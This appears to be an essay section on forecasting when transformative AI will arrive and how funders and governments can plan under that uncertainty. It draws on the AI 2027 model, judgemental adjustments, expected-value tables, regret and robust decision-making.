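- *Disasters that kill everyone are rare.* That depends on the comparison. No major invention has wiped out humanity, but by Alexander's count, each more intelligent human species wiped out the one before it.
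- *Extinction is only one of a hundred possibilities.* The possibilities aren't equally likely, and anybody can make the list longer by inventing more of them.
- *Nobody has proved the danger.* Early in the coronavirus pandemic, doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, because nobody had yet done a study.

These replies are convincing, but the second is also a problem for Alexander. He says we should give a statement a 50% probability if we're totally uncertain about it. But we could be totally uncertain whether AI will surpass us before 2030, during the 2030s or later, and those can't all be 50% likely. So ignorance alone doesn't justify either calm or a particular probability of disaster.

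titotal doesn't commit the fallacy, since a plan that is robust to extreme uncertainty has to cope with AI arriving early. Both sides want robust plans and both think the forecast is very uncertain. One thing they do disagree about is whether publishing a number makes people overconfident.

There is some evidence that a forecast's stated uncertainty can get lost when the press reports it. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that the *Guardian* and several other outlets misreported the group's views. Its forecasters had considered 2027 the single most likely year, but Kokotajlo's median for the superhuman coder was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. Some articles implied that the group had been confident about 2027, although it had stated its uncertainty several times in the scenario. Some also compared the old most likely year with a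 date from the new model's median settings, which exaggerated the delay.

But a number can also help people disagree productively. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* raises the concern that readers will anchor on the table of risks Ord later published, but argues that the table is still welcome because readers can see where they differ from him. Neither titotal nor the AI Futures Project measured how readers' confidence changed, so this part of the dispute remains open.

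They also seem to differ about which mistake would be worse. Sarma and colleagues give the case for each side. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments haven't prepared, companies could deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, an early start will still have produced useful testing laboratories and trained staff. On the other side, premature regulation can protect large companies from start-ups and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions it prevents. The argument that it is better to be safe can also justify almost any amount of spending. Which mistake is worse depends on the plan, since a student who delays law school for a year risks far less than a government that bans a technology.

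### Adjusting a model by judgement

Forecasters who distrust their own model often keep it but adjust its answer. In April 2025, the two versions of the AI 2027 model gave Lifland medians of August 2027 and December 2028 for the arrival of a superhuman coder. His own median was 2030, because the models might contain mistakes or omit something and because other methods pointed to later dates. When he and his colleagues later fixed the known errors, the August 2027 median moved to November 2029, so his adjustment had roughly accounted for errors that nobody had found when he made it.

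By January 2026 he was adjusting the new model's forecasts in both directions. He expected the automated coder to arrive about a year and a half later than the model predicted, and AI that matches top human experts at nearly everything to arrive about a year and a half earlier. He made the second adjustment to account for the automation of hardware and the wider economy, which the model leaves out.

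If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, the faulty model's forecast of August 2027 for the easier coding milestone will have been closer than Lifland's more careful forecast of 2030. One forecast isn't enough to show whether adjustment helps, but this is a reason not to assume that caution always means a later date.

An adjustment is easier to check when the forecaster publishes it separately, with its size and the reason for it. If somebody adds hardware automation to the AI Futures Model, the forecaster has to remove the adjustment for its absence, or the forecast will count the same effect twice.

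People with several models can also weight them. In a review of published timelines, Epoch AI combined its staff's subjective weights on different forecasts, treating model-based forecasts separately from judgement-based ones. Averaging the probabilities is better than averaging the dates. If one model predicts 2027 and another predicts 2060, the average date is around 2043, which neither model predicts.

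In his review of Bio Anchors for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander recommends using such forecasts as small updates that turn near-total uncertainty into partial uncertainty. Whether a small update is worth the trouble depends on the choice someone faces.

### Two timelines and three plans

Return to the funder in 2025, and suppose she has three ways to spend her budget. She can *sprint*, by paying for safeguards that will be ready within two years. She can *build*, by training researchers and founding institutions that pay off after ten. Or she can *split* the money. These invented scores show how much good each plan does:

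| Plan | Superhuman coder by end of 2027 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 100 | 30 |
| Build | 10 | 100 |
| Split | 70 | 80 |

If p is the probability of the early date, the expected scores are

- Sprint: 30 + 70p
- Build: 100 − 90p
- Split: 80 − 10p

Building is best when p is below 25%, sprinting is best when it is above 62.5%, and splitting is best in between.

A funder who took the AI 2027 model at face value would have split her budget with either version, because 55% and 30% are both in the middle range. An error that moved the median date by 27 months would not have changed her decision. Our funder gives the model only half the weight, so her probability is 30% with the original version and 17.5% with the corrected one. She would split her budget in the first case and build in the second, so the correction changes her decision even though she trusts the model less.

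She also doesn't need to know exactly how much weight the model deserves if she is sure that it should be well under or well over 40%. With a fallback of 5% and a model that gives 55%, her probability passes 25% when the weight passes 40%.

The compromise works here because half the budget does more than half the good, as it would if she funded the best projects first. Now suppose each programme needs a minimum size to work properly, so that splitting scores only 50 and 60. Its expected score is then 60 − 10p, which is never the best. Building is best when p is below about 44%, and sprinting above that. Without a good compromise, even a rough estimate of p becomes useful, as long as it isn't too close to 44%.

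### Planning without a forecast

In 1982, as a British fleet sailed for the Falkland Islands, sceptics at RAND challenged their colleagues to use the organisation's combat simulations to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying the simulations were for insight, not prediction. The sceptics wondered what insight from a model was worth if nobody trusted its predictions.

One answer is *robust decision-making*, which Robert Lempert helped to develop at RAND. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) says it aims to improve decisions rather than predictions. Analysts run a model under thousands of different assumptions to find the conditions in which a plan fails. They then change the plan, or choose warning signs for when to change it, and test it again.

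In an early study, Lempert and a colleague compared climate policies across 1,611 simulated futures. All the simulations reproduced the economic history of 1950 to 2000, but their emissions for the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. A combination of carbon taxes and technology subsidies did reasonably well across a wide range of these futures. The researchers didn't have to establish which future was right, much as a funder with a good compromise doesn't have to choose between titotal's curves.

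Planners can compare plans without probabilities by using *regret*, the gap between a plan's score and the best score available in that future. In the original table, sprinting has a worst regret of 70, building 90 and splitting 30, so a planner who wants to limit regret splits the budget. If splitting gets the lower scores of 50 and 60, its worst regret is 50, still the smallest. But whatever the probability of early AI, either sprinting or building then scores at least five points higher on average, so limiting regret can lead to a plan that no probability would support.

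Several proposals for AI follow the same general approach. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* suggests generating thousands of scenarios and designing policies that do well in almost all of them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, instead of trying to win a race or slow it down. The proposal in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) looks much like the split budget. The paper treats a broad range of timelines as plausible and calls for "anytime" safety measures that developers can apply whenever necessary, alongside research that could take many years.

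### Ranges, and the value of finding out more

A planner who can't settle on a single probability can still use a range. If the funder thinks that p is somewhere between 5% and 20%, she should build, without needing to narrow the range further. If her range is 30% to 55%, she should split. Only a range that includes a switching point, such as 15% to 40%, leaves her undecided, and she can then investigate whether p is above or below that point.

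A decision-maker can calculate the value of investigating before she acts. At p = 30%, splitting the budget has an expected score of 77. Suppose a study would move her probability to either 10% or 50%, with equal chance. At 10% she would build and expect 91, and at 50% she would split and expect 75. The average is 83, six points more than she would expect without the study. If waiting for the study would lower her expected score by more than six points, she should act now. A study that could only move her to 28% or 32% is worth nothing for this decision, however good the research is, because she would split the budget in either case.

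Sarma and colleagues make a similar case for better forecasting, mainly to reduce surprise and to tell decision-makers when to revisit a plan. One signal they suggest is an AI that can complete, without help, software projects lasting several weeks. But they advise against making the response automatic, because people argue about what a threshold means even as AI crosses it. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that were meant to stay difficult for years, but none of those milestones alone changed policy dramatically.
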